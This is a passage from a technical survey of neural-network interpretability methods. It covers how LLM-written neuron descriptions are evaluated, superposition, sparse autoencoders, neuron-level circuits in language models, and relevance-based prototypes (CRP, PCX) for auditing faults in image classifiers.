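Another test is whether a description is specific enough to distinguish its neuron from others. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) applied this test to transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B. An attribution graph shows which of a model's internal components contributed to one output and how they influenced one another. Transcoders replace an MLP layer with many learned components that are rarely active.

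In one test, GPT-5 mini was given texts that activate a feature and the tokens the feature promotes, and had to pick its description from ten. It was right 79.9% of the time, against 10% for guessing. In the other, it was given a description and ten texts, and had to pick the five that strongly activated the feature. The other five strongly activated different features. Its accuracy was 85.4%, against 50% for guessing. These are good results, but both tests use top examples, and a description can distinguish a feature from nine others while leaving out most of what activates it.

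Patel and colleagues mainly wanted to sort features into groups with similar meanings, which takes a person one to two hours for a full graph. They had GPT-5 mini sort the features using their descriptions, then tested the groups on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. A model was given a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group, or the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

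| Judge | Finding the feature: automatic / human groups | Finding the texts: automatic / human groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 93.4% / 66.6% | 83.2% / 81.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.3% / 65.7% | 81.3% / 81.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.9% / 58.3% | 70.9% / 72.0% |

The first test favoured GPT-5 mini's groups, which makes their large lead less impressive. GPT-5 mini had formed them by comparing feature descriptions, and the test asks a model to match those same descriptions with the groups. People may have grouped the features on other evidence. When the judges had to match texts instead of descriptions, the two kinds of groups did about equally well.

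For prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the method found a group for the unstated middle step, here Texas, in 97 of 100 cases. The researchers then switched such groups off, which made the right answer less likely, and doubled their activation, which made it more likely. This is better evidence for the label "Texas" than any matching score, because the test measures the model's own output.

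### When one language model grades another

In many of these tests, one language model writes the description and another grades it, or the same model does both, so a high score may come from shared habits. If a neuron responds to finance and the first model describes it as "capital", the second may interpret the word in the same sense and score it highly, while an auditor may take it to mean a capital city. Optimising descriptions for a grader adds to the risk. Transluce trained its describing model on the candidate descriptions that its predicting model scored highest, and Puri and colleagues attribute the low purity of Transluce's descriptions to this.

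The grader also makes mistakes. Puri and colleagues had several models rate how clearly texts expressed a concept and compared the ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini, their usual grader, agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing the concept and 45% of those it rated in between. Discarding the middle category removes many doubtful cases. But GPT-4o is also a language model, so agreement with it doesn't guarantee that a rating is correct.

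Patel and colleagues replaced the judge, which is an easy precaution. A different judge can reveal a model's bias toward its own wording, but it can't remove an advantage built into the test, such as reusing the descriptions that formed the groups. Giving the judge less to decide is safer. If a language model only writes the test sentences, the neuron's measured activation determines the score, although the sentences may cover only the most obvious cases. Some descriptions can be tested without a language model. Huang and colleagues used a short program to check descriptions about spelling, because GPT-3.5 receives tokens rather than individual letters.

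People could also do more of the grading. Oikarinen and colleagues know of no human study that used a score that passes their checks, mainly because people would have to label many inputs that don't contain the concept. They suggest having people judge only the inputs that activate the neuron to measure recall, using generated inputs to measure precision, and combining the two into an F1 score.

Feldhus and Kopf recommend studying the models that write the descriptions, for example to see whether they favour simple concepts such as city names and miss grammatical relations. They also call for a shared benchmark of components with agreed "gold" descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that many real neurons have a single correct description, because some respond to several concepts and others to patterns that have no name. This objection is convincing for neurons in a trained network but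 much weaker for functions like those in FIND, whose makers know what each function does.

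## Is the single neuron the right unit to explain?

A list of neuron descriptions explains a network best if every neuron has one meaning and every concept has its own neuron. Real networks often meet neither condition, since some neurons are polysemantic (they have several meanings) and many neurons can share one concept. Some researchers therefore explain other units, such as combinations, parts or groups of neurons.

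### Superposition and redundancy

A likely cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can't be negative, and the network has to tell dogs, cars and water apart. If dogs activate only neuron 1 and cars only neuron 2, water has to activate both. If water activated only neuron 1, the next layer couldn't distinguish it from a stronger or weaker response to dogs.

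The table shows one such arrangement. Its last three columns are scores that the next layer could compute from the activations n₁ and n₂. The dog score is n₁ − n₂, the car score is n₂ − n₁, and the water score is n₁ + n₂ − 1, with negative results set to zero.

| Picture | n₁ | n₂ | Dog score | Car score | Water score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
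| Water | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to dogs and water, and neuron 2 to cars and water. However the three concepts are rearranged, each neuron still responds to at least two of them. Only one concept can leave neuron 1 inactive, the one that activates neuron 2 alone, and the same reasoning applies to neuron 2.

The next layer can still recover each concept when it appears alone. But a picture of both a dog and a car scores high for water and gets no score for dog or car, so superposition suits concepts that rarely appear together.

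Redundancy means that several neurons respond to the same concept, which is one reason ablating a single neuron may change nothing. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) found more than a hundred dog-related neurons in a version of ResNet-50.

### Measuring clarity and polysemanticity

SemanticLens includes automatic measures of how readable each neuron in a network is. It crops each of a neuron's activating examples to the relevant part, then uses a second model to turn the crop into a vector, so that similar pictures get similar vectors. The second model can be an image-text model such as CLIP, but the default for these measures is DINOv2, which was trained only on images.

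Clarity is the average similarity between all pairs of a neuron's n examples:

clarity = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) cos(v_i, v_j)

where v_i is the vector for example i. For polysemanticity, the software sorts the examples into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each to get s₁ and s₂, and compares the sums:

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(s₁, s₂)

Suppose a neuron's four examples are two near-identical dogs and two near-identical cars, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between them. Two of the six possible pairs match, so clarity is 0.33, and polysemanticity is 1. If all four examples instead show grass against different backgrounds, and every pair has a similarity of 0.5, clarity is 0.5. Adding the vectors within each cluster partly averages out the backgrounds, so the two sums have a similarity of 0.67 and polysemanticity is 0.33.

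To measure redundancy, the software finds the neuron most similar to each neuron and averages these similarities over all the neurons. High redundancy doesn't prove that the neurons have the same function. Zebra stripes and fish stripes look alike, but a classifier may use them for different classes.

Dreyer and colleagues compared the measures with the judgements of more than 218 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some participants saw three sets of pictures, two of them from the same neuron, and picked the odd one out. Others rated how easily they could see a common theme, or counted the themes in a neuron's top 20 pictures. The measures correlated with these judgements at above 0.74. In the odd-one-out task, participants were right 85.6% of the time, while using vector similarity to pick the odd set gave the right answer over 97% of the time.

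The measures may agree with human judgements somewhat less than the results suggest. The researchers kept 218 of 306 submissions, excluding the others mainly because participants did badly on control questions. In the polysemanticity study, those questions used neurons with the highest clarity scores as examples of a single theme, so the filter may have favoured people whose judgements match the measure. Like other methods based on top examples, the measures also ignore lower activations.

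Dreyer and colleagues applied the measures to popular image classifiers and found clearer neurons in ResNets than in vision transformers. They suggest this is because ResNets set negative sums to zero, which ties a high activation to a specific pattern, whereas transformers often use functions that make it easier to superimpose concepts. But every neuron in the user study came from a ResNet. The method for cropping pictures to the relevant part was also not available for transformers, so the researchers used a rougher one that could leave in more background and lower the clarity score. Zimmermann and colleagues had found that people predicted neurons' responses about equally well in all nine of their models, so the difference may matter little for that task.

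Other results also fit superposition. The narrow ResNet-18 had more polysemantic neurons, while the wide ResNet-101 had more redundant ones. Networks trained to distinguish many classes had more polysemantic neurons than networks trained only to separate animals from objects, as expected if they had to store more concepts in the same space. Penalizing large activations during training made neurons clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant in almost all cases. How well single neurons work as units of explanation therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

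### Do networks depend more on readable neurons?

An early argument against studying single neurons was that the most readable ones might not matter much. Morcos and colleagues tested a version of this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) by measuring each neuron's class selectivity, meaning how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the others, and ablating neurons to see how much performance fell. In simple networks that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was only 0.095. In networks that classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective channels tended to do less damage.

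Class selectivity is an imperfect measure of how easy a neuron is to understand. A neuron that detects fur is easy to understand even if it responds to every mammal. Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some neurons matter a great deal for particular classes, and that neurons are more class-specific than random directions. Neurons and random directions differed little in their effect on overall accuracy. An auditor looking for something like the horse classifier's source tag therefore needs the accuracy for each class.

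*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that redundancy makes single-neuron ablations hard to interpret. Studies that ablated many neurons together suggested that selectivity helps the network a little. Instead of ablating neurons, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from their results that networks don't need to learn selective neurons and sometimes do worse with them. But it also cites a language-model study in which ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

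These experiments answer different questions. Someone designing a network may care whether it could do without selective neurons. An auditor examines a finished network, which may rely on such a neuron even if another network could have learned the task without one.

### Learning new directions with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts in combinations of neurons. It is a small extra network that converts a layer's activations x into a longer list of features f, only a few of which are active at once:

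f = ρ(W(x − c) + b)

Training sets the weights W, the constants c and b, and a second set of weights that reconstructs x from f. The dog, car and water scores in the earlier table are what an SAE would ideally compute from the two neurons. Each score has one meaning when the concepts appear alone, and the SAE can reconstruct the water activations of 0.7 for both neurons by multiplying the score of 0.4 by 1.75. But for the picture with a dog and a car, it would reconstruct 1.75 and 1.75 instead of 1 and 1.

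In a real model, such reconstruction errors are activity that the features don't explain. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects this and other objections from earlier work. A concept may split into several narrower features, or a specific feature may absorb cases that a general one should cover, so SAE features can be polysemantic too. SAEs also rely on possibly false assumptions about the geometry and frequency of concepts. Keeping an SAE up to date as the model trains takes extra computation.

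### Splitting a neuron by what feeds it

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original neurons but splits the polysemantic ones. It is based on the hypothesis that a neuron has several meanings because several circuits share it. If so, different neurons in the layer below should activate it on different pictures.

PURE takes the 100 pictures that activate neuron k most and calculates, for each one, how much every neuron i in the layer below contributed:

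R_i = a_i · ∂a_k/∂a_i

The derivative is how much a_k changes for each unit of a_i. Suppose neuron k receives input from a fur neuron with weight 2 and from a neuron for maze-like lines with weight 3. A hairy dog activates the fur neuron at 4 and the line neuron at 0, so the contributions are (8, 0). A maze activates them at 0 and 3, so the contributions are (0, 9). Neuron k has a similar activation in both cases, 8 and 9, but the lists of contributions are very different. PURE clusters these lists and treats each cluster as a "virtual neuron". For a new picture, it computes the contributions and picks the closest cluster.

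An older method clusters the activations of the neuron's whole layer, but these also reflect parts of the picture that are irrelevant to the neuron. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, and the older method could treat two pictures with this feature as very different because one also showed a boat and the other an aeroplane. PURE is less affected because it uses only what contributed to the neuron's activation.

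In three ResNets, PURE separated the examples better than the older method, measured by distances between CLIP vectors. Dreyer and colleagues did not test whether people find the virtual neurons easier to interpret. The main tests always used two clusters, so even a neuron with one meaning would be split in two. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues object that existing methods rely on a fixed number of clusters and suit only certain architectures. They propose a more general clustering method meant to cover transformers too.

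### Are language-model circuits small when made of neurons?

Arora and colleagues, who work at Transluce and Stanford University, argue that researchers gave up on neurons in language models too early. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that choose the right verb after a subject, such as "are" after "The parents". A useful circuit contains few components and still reproduces the model's behaviour when the software fixes everything outside it at average values. They measure this as

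faithfulness = (m_C − m_0) / (m_M − m_0)

where m is how much higher the right verb scores than the wrong one. It is m_M for the full model, m_C when only the circuit is intact and m_0 when every component is at its average value. If these are 5, 4.6 and 1, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. (FADE's score of the same name measures something else.) The researchers also ablated the circuit itself, to check that the rest of the model could not do the task without it.

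Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP layer, which mixes the activations of many neurons. Using the activations directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The mixed outputs have no natural axes, whereas each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, which may lead the model to align concepts with neurons.

A better way to select neurons closed the remaining gap with SAEs. The researchers used RelP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that needs one backward pass per example, whereas their version of the usual method needed ten. RelP treats nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and halves the relevance wherever the model multiplies two signals. Without the halving, a product such as 3 × 4 = 12 would assign 12 to each factor and 24 in total, violating conservation of relevance.

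With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and SAE circuits needed about as many features. Neurons also came close to the SAEs on two Gemma 2 models with the usual selection method. This is good evidence that neurons can compete with SAE features on this kind of task, but it comes from four sets of sentences built from simple templates. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that circuits of neurons are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

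Their second example shows how much selection is involved. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the software found 257 important neurons in the chat version of the model. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the groups, changing the activation changed the model's top answer in line with the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital. Single neurons can therefore have a clear role, but the six groups cover only 9% of the neurons the software found.

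### Describing groups of neurons

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) automates the grouping. It uses the same method to find a circuit, then gives each neuron a profile of how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. Tracing contributions through the model matters because a neuron may depend on words far back in the text. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in Llama's first three layers.

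To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates one similarity for their inputs and another for their outputs, then combines them with the harmonic mean. If the input similarity is 0.9 and the output similarity is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 2 · 0.9 · 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. Neurons that respond to the same words but have different effects therefore tend to be in different groups. Language models then describe what activates each group and how it affects the output.

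Arora and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions with an expert's for eight groups that people had formed for the Dallas question. They scored the descriptions by correlation, as OpenAI had done, but used contributions instead of activations. On average, the automatic descriptions scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while the expert's scored 0.78 and 0.65. The automatic descriptions had the advantage of being the best of 20 attempts, with a language model as the grader.

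ADAG's own groups gave results that were easy to check. The model normally answered the Dallas question with "Austin", with 96.5% probability. After the researchers ablated a group labelled as promoting the first token of a capital city, the top answer was "Texas", at 93.4%. Ablating most other groups changed little. ADAG also found groups of neurons that affected how often the model gave unsafe medical advice. However, the user has to choose the number of groups, and choosing a different number could divide the same neurons differently.

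### Comparing the units

| Unit | Size of explanation | Faithfulness | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | About 200 for verb agreement | Near 1 on that task | None beyond finding the circuit |
| SAE features | About as many on the same task | Similar, but with reconstruction errors | Training an SAE and keeping it in memory |
| PURE's virtual neurons | At least two per split neuron | No comparable test | A partial backward pass for each of 100 pictures per neuron |
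| ADAG's groups | 64 for the questions about capitals | Ablating some groups has the expected effect | Grouping, plus many calls to language models |

PURE splits units, which leaves more of them to explain but makes each one simpler, while ADAG groups them, which leaves fewer but may hide differences within a group. Combining the two could make sense for a network that is both polysemantic and redundant, since splitting addresses the polysemanticity and grouping addresses the redundancy.

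Evidence is mixed on whether SAE features are more readable than neurons. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted SAE features into 270 groups, and the groups' descriptions predicted activations on new data better than a neuron-based baseline did. But Avrahamy and colleagues found that vocabulary channels in neurons' own weights passed an activation test more often than SAE components did.

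Defenders of SAEs can also object that a small circuit doesn't show that its neurons have single meanings. In the two-neuron example, an auditor whose pictures each show one dog or one car would find a tiny, perfectly faithful circuit. Neuron 1 would look like a dog neuron and neuron 2 like a car neuron, but both labels would fail on a picture of a lake. The 200 neurons for verb agreement could likewise have other meanings that don't come up in sentences about parents and secretaries. As with BERT's neurons, an auditor who wants to use the labels beyond those sentences has to test them on other kinds of text.

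## How are prototypes built from the relevance of neurons?

A heatmap shows where a network found evidence in an image, but not what it recognised there. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method by Lapuschkin and colleagues that sorts a model's decisions by clustering their heatmaps, has the same limitation. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, by Dreyer and colleagues, introduced Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a method that instead sorts decisions by how much each neuron contributed. PCX uses an earlier method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), to show what those neurons respond to.

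### Tracing one neuron's contribution

Ordinary heatmaps of bird photographs almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) introduces CRP, a method for finding out what the network uses in such regions.

CRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation with a filter. It starts at a class score and passes relevance down as usual until it reaches the layer that contains the chosen neuron. There it sets the relevance of every other neuron to zero, and then it continues down to the pixels. The relevance that neuron i receives from neuron j in the filtered layer is

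R_(i←j) = (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) · δ_jc · R_j

where c is the chosen neuron and δ_jc is 1 if j is c and 0 otherwise. The other symbols have the same meaning as in ordinary relevance propagation. In an image network, c is usually a whole channel, and the filter keeps all of its positions.

Suppose the backward pass splits a dog score of 8 into a relevance of 5 for a fur neuron and 3 for an eye neuron in the same layer. The filtered pass for fur propagates only the 5 back to the pixels. If the rules conserve relevance, the fur heatmap sums to 5, so fur accounts for 62.5% of the score. The fur and eye heatmaps add up to the ordinary one. A pixel that gets 2 from fur and 1 from the eye has a relevance of 3 in the ordinary heatmap, which doesn't show how much came from each neuron.

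Achtibat and colleagues applied CRP to a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, with its black eye and red stripe. CRP showed that the largest contribution came from a channel that responds to dots, and located the dots on the bird's torso.

The backward pass can also start at the neuron's own activation, in which case it shows what activated the neuron, whether or not the network used that activation. This difference matters for neurons that look redundant. In VGG-16, an image classifier, Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that all responded to buttons or keys and were active on similar parts of the same pictures. For the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. An auditor who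 merged the four channels because their activations are similar would lose a distinction that the network uses to tell the two classes apart.

### Examples chosen by relevance

A heatmap for one neuron still needs a description of what the neuron responds to. The usual activating examples can mislead here, because an image may activate a neuron strongly without the network using the response. Achtibat and colleagues therefore rank images by

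T(x) = Σ_i R_i(x | class)

which adds up the channel's relevance for a chosen class over all positions i. They call this Relevance Maximization, or RelMax.

Ranking images by a neuron's activation can give a different order than ranking them by its relevance. Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts activation x₂ from activation x₁ and sets negative results to zero. An image with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 12 gives −2, so the next neuron stays inactive and passes no relevance down. An image with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1 gives 3, so x₁ contributes to the prediction. The first image therefore ranks higher by the activation x₁ but lower by the relevance of x₁.

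One VGG-16 channel looked mostly like a car detector when Achtibat and colleagues ranked images by activation. Of the ten classes that activated it most on average, eight were related to cars and the others were bananas and artichokes. When they ranked by relevance instead, the top classes were alligator, limousine and crocodile. The channel responds to both cars and coarse patterns, and the network uses the pattern response mainly to recognise reptiles, not fruit. In the top alligator picture, the channel was the second most relevant in its layer, with 5.1% of the total relevance. In the ambulance picture that activated it most, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%.

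Because relevance is specific to a class, the same neuron can have different examples for different classes. Another channel responded to thin white strokes, which the network used to detect watermarks for "safe", "whistle", "mop" and several other classes, whiskers for "puma" and the web for "spiderweb". Removing the channel to stop the network relying on watermarks could therefore damage its predictions for classes that use the channel legitimately. One prediction also depended on the channel less than its relevance suggested. When the researchers switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark in a picture of a safe, the network still recognised the safe.

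Selecting examples by relevance also has a weakness, because it leaves out inputs that activate a neuron but don't affect the chosen output. Those activations could matter for another class or in another setting. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at examples selected by activation as well as by relevance.

A study on Amazon Mechanical Turk also tested whether CRP heatmaps with relevance-based examples help people. It used two classifiers trained for the study, one of which relied on a black border around the image. Five groups of 25 participants each saw explanations from a different method and judged whether the border had influenced a prediction.

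| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with relevance-based examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients heatmaps | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps, came second. Users of Integrated Gradients, which produces fine-grained ones, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet they were the most confident. CRP users rated their explanations the least clear, probably because they had more to look at. CRP's advantage in accuracy is large, but the participants knew which feature to look for. Finding an unknown fault is harder, and people would first have to decide which of hundreds of neurons to inspect.

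### From relevance scores to prototypes

PCX reduces this work by looking for patterns in the relevance of all the neurons in a layer. For each training image of a class, it runs one backward pass from the class score and records the relevance of every neuron in the chosen layer. For a channel, it adds up the relevance at all positions, so a flamingo on the left of a picture can get the same scores as one on the right. It then scales the scores so that their absolute values sum to 1. The scaled scores form a vector ν, which represents the image as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

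If the network recognises a class in several ways, the points should form several clouds. PCX describes them with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions:

p_k(ν) = Σ_i λ_i N(ν; μ_i, C_i)

Here p_k is the density for class k, λ_i is the weight of cloud i, μ_i is its centre and C_i is its covariance matrix, which describes its width and shape. The weights add up to 1. Each bell-shaped part has the density

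N(ν; μ, C) = exp(−½ (ν − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (ν − μ)) / ((2π)^(n/2) √det C)

where n is the number of neurons. The density is highest at the centre and falls faster in directions where the cloud is narrow. The user chooses the number of Gaussians. A simpler clustering algorithm, k-means, provides starting centres, and the fitting procedure then adjusts the centres, covariances and weights.

Each Gaussian gives one prototype, and its centre μ_i is the prototype's typical pattern of relevance. The centre is an average and usually matches no real image exactly, so PCX illustrates it with the training image whose vector lies closest. That image contains things that play no part in the prototype, so it helps to show several of the closest images together with the neurons that matter most. The software can also report how many training images each prototype covers.

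Comparing prototypes across classes, with one prototype per class, also showed that VGG-16 used similar features for two birds, the brambling and the robin. The cosine similarity between their prototypes was 80%, and orange-brown colour contributed to both. A grey-and-white spotted texture mattered more for the brambling, while the robin depended more on a combination of brown, white and black patches.

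### Comparing a new image with the prototypes

When the network classifies a new image, PCX calculates its relevance vector in the same way. The log-likelihood L_k(ν) = log p_k(ν) indicates how ordinary the decision is for the predicted class. The prototype with the highest log-density is the best match, and the difference

Δ_i = ν − μ_i

shows which neurons contributed more or less than is typical for it.

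In an invented example, a flamingo class has two concepts, water and red. One prototype, for flamingos standing in water, is centred at (0.6, 0.3). The other, for close-ups of the plumage, is centred at (0.1, 0.7). Both prototypes have a variance of 0.01 for each concept and no correlation between the concepts. A new image has the relevance vector (0.7, 0.1), with the rest of its relevance on other concepts.

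| | Water prototype | Plumage prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Difference Δ | (0.1, −0.2) | (0.6, −0.6) |
| Squared distance divided by the variance | 5 | 72 |
| Log-density | 2.77 − 2.5 ≈ 0.3 | 2.77 − 36 ≈ −33 |

The 2.77 comes from the denominator of the density formula, which is 2π · 0.01, or about 0.063. A log-density can be positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. The water prototype clearly fits better. Compared with this prototype, the network used water 0.1 more and red 0.2 less, so the picture may show a pale flamingo in a lot of water.

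If the two prototypes have equal weights, the new image's log-likelihood under the whole class is about −0.4. An auditor can interpret this number only by comparing it with the log-likelihoods of ordinary images. About 8% of images drawn from the water Gaussian would lie further from its centre than the new image, so a cutoff meant to flag the most unusual 5% would not flag it.

Covariances also let PCX detect unusual combinations of concepts. Suppose that among images of flamingos in water, those with more relevance on water usually have less on red, with a correlation of −0.8. An image whose relevance is 0.1 above the centre on water and 0.1 below it on red then has a scaled squared distance of 1.1 from the centre. If the image is 0.1 above the centre on both, that distance is 10, although each concept deviates by the same amount in both cases.

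### Relevance against activation

The same procedure could cluster activations, which don't require a backward pass. Dreyer and colleagues compared activations with relevances on 20 ImageNet classes with three networks. The table shows the VGG-16 results, averaged over the layers. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | What it measures | Relevance | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How far the class score falls when the prototype's top neurons are switched off | 12.2 | 11.1 |
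| Stability | How similar the prototypes are when computed from different parts of the data | 91.7 | 98.7 |
| Sparseness | How much a prototype concentrates on a few neurons | 37.1 | 11.4 |
| Coverage | How often a new image is matched with the right prototype | 56.4 | 24.8 |
| Outlier detection | How well the likelihood separates known classes from others in the same animal family | 70.9 | 55.8 |

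The coverage test used eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat, with one prototype for each. On one network, the score without relevance was already above the 12.5% expected from guessing, and using relevance more than doubled it. Relevance also raised coverage on the other two networks, from 41.6 to 66.5 for ResNet-18 and from 36.1 to 71.3 for EfficientNet-B0.

Part of this advantage may come from how relevance is computed. The computation starts from the score of the class being explained, so the relevance vector contains information about that class, while activations don't depend on that choice. But an auditor using PCX wants to know how the network reached a particular output, so this information belongs in the explanation.

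The choice of relevance rule also matters. Dreyer and colleagues used the ε-rule in all layers. Combining different rules across layers, which practitioners often prefer for heatmaps, was more stable but reached a coverage of only 42.3 on VGG-16. The best rule for readable heatmaps may therefore not be the best for finding prototypes.

### Detecting foreign inputs

A classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, even when the input belongs to none. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether a low likelihood can identify such inputs. They ran classifiers on images from unrelated datasets, including indoor scenes and close-ups of textures, and compared PCX with three established detectors. The first uses the network's highest class probability. The Energy method combines all the class scores. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the activations are from those typical of each class.

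The results are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), the same pairwise score that INVERT uses, here comparing foreign images with ordinary ones. They are percentages averaged over four foreign datasets and three networks, and random guessing would score 50.

| Training data of the classifier | PCX | Highest probability | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 87.4 | 80.8 |
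| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.5 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet (tested on 50 classes) | 99.1 | 95.9 | 99.6 | 84.3 |

PCX did best on CUB-200, the bird dataset, and Energy was slightly ahead on the other two datasets. Energy's low average on CUB-200 comes mostly from EfficientNet-B0, where it did worse than chance on one of the foreign datasets. On the other two networks it averaged about 96, against 98.5 for PCX. An auditor who only needs to detect foreign inputs could reasonably use Energy, which is simpler to compute. PCX has the advantage of also showing which neurons made an input look foreign or familiar.

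All of these tests used a single prototype per class. They support using relevance vectors to detect unusual inputs, but don't show that dividing a class into several prototypes improves detection.

### Faults in ImageNet classifiers

Dreyer and colleagues also examined the prototypes, usually eight per class, and found several kinds of problem in ImageNet and the networks trained on it.

Some prototypes consisted of images with the wrong label. The class "tiger cat" had prototypes for tigers, and "passenger car", which is meant for railway carriages, had prototypes for buses and ordinary cars. The class "lacewing", a delicate insect, included Leopard Lacewing butterflies. ImageNet's makers collected pictures by searching for the class names, which probably explains these errors. Someone reading heatmaps one at a time could dismiss a single tiger as a stray image, but a whole prototype of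 tigers shows that the mistake is common enough for the network to have learned it.

Other prototypes showed that the network relied on features that only accompany the object. It used fences to recognise white wolves, and dogs to recognise tennis balls. In the "carton" class, the most characteristic feature was a grey Chinese watermark across the whole picture. INVERT had also found a neuron for Chinese text with a large weight for "carton", so two different methods revealed the same fault. In a smaller group of carton pictures, cats sat in boxes, and the network counted cat features as evidence for a carton.

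Networks can also use picture quality as a feature. Many training images of "Windsor tie" have a low resolution, and VGG-16 learned to associate blur with the class. The researchers discovered how this could cause errors when they investigated a failure of their detector. It had accepted a blurry photograph from another dataset as an ordinary Windsor tie, because blur contributed strongly to both the prediction and the prototype. In the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, one prototype consisted of soldiers whose heads were outside the frame. Automatic cropping had removed the helmet from the training images, and the network had learned to use the uniform.

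These cases are well illustrated, but the researchers chose them by inspection and did not measure how many faults PCX misses. They also did not remove the watermark or the blur from test images to see how much the predictions depend on them. A suspicious prototype therefore gives an auditor a reason to run that experiment.

### Choosing the number of prototypes

The number of prototypes affects what an auditor will notice. With one prototype for "fireboat", the typical image was a boat spraying water. Two prototypes separated the boats spraying water from those that weren't, and four also separated them by the strength of the spray. The cats in cartons got their own prototype only when there were more prototypes.

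Too few prototypes can also make a strange decision look normal. If PCX fitted a single Gaussian to equal numbers of images from the two invented flamingo prototypes, the Gaussian's centre would be at (0.35, 0.5). An image at that point would count as perfectly typical, although it fits neither of the ways the network recognises flamingos.

In tests by Dreyer and colleagues, using more prototypes per class improved coverage and outlier detection, and made each prototype concentrate on fewer neurons. But the prototypes also depended more on which training images were sampled. Someone also has to examine them all, and eight per class would mean 8,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers leave choosing the number automatically to future work. Until there is a way to do that, an auditor can try several numbers and put the most trust in the prototypes that keep appearing.

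The amount of data is another limit, because covariance estimates become unstable when there are few images. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels, so one covariance matrix contains 131,328 distinct numbers. CUB-200 has only about 30 training photographs per species, and each prototype would get even fewer if a species had several. A simpler version of PCX ignores covariances and measures the ordinary distance to the nearest prototype. It averaged 97.1 in the foreign-input test on CUB-200, less than one point below the full version, and seems the safer choice for a small dataset.

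### When a typical decision is wrong

The likelihood measures how closely a decision resembles the network's decisions on its training images. If the network learned a bad rule, decisions that follow it will look typical. A wooden crate with the Chinese watermark, for example, could fit the carton prototype very well and not be flagged as an outlier. Searching only for outliers would miss this kind of fault, so Dreyer and colleagues also inspect the prototypes.

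An auditor who has found a few suspicious images will want to find the others like them. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a way to do this. Software first finds a direction h in the layer's activations that separates the suspicious examples from other inputs. It then gives every input x the score

s(x) = hᵀa(x)

where a(x) is the vector of activations, and a person checks the inputs with the highest scores. Their corrections give a better direction, and the search can start again. A direction can combine many neurons, so this works even if no single neuron represents the fault.

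Unusual decisions can still be correct. VGG-16 correctly recognised an ostrich behind a fence, but PCX flagged the decision because the fence contributed far more than it does in the nearest prototype, and features of the head's shape were missing. The reasons for the decision are worth checking because the network may use the fence as evidence for an ostrich.

Dreyer and colleagues suggest that once a person has examined the prototypes, software can validate every new decision that fits one of them. This would save a lot of work, but a person who approves the carton prototype without noticing the watermark also approves every later decision that relies on it. Achtibat and colleagues point out that such watermarks can be hard to see.

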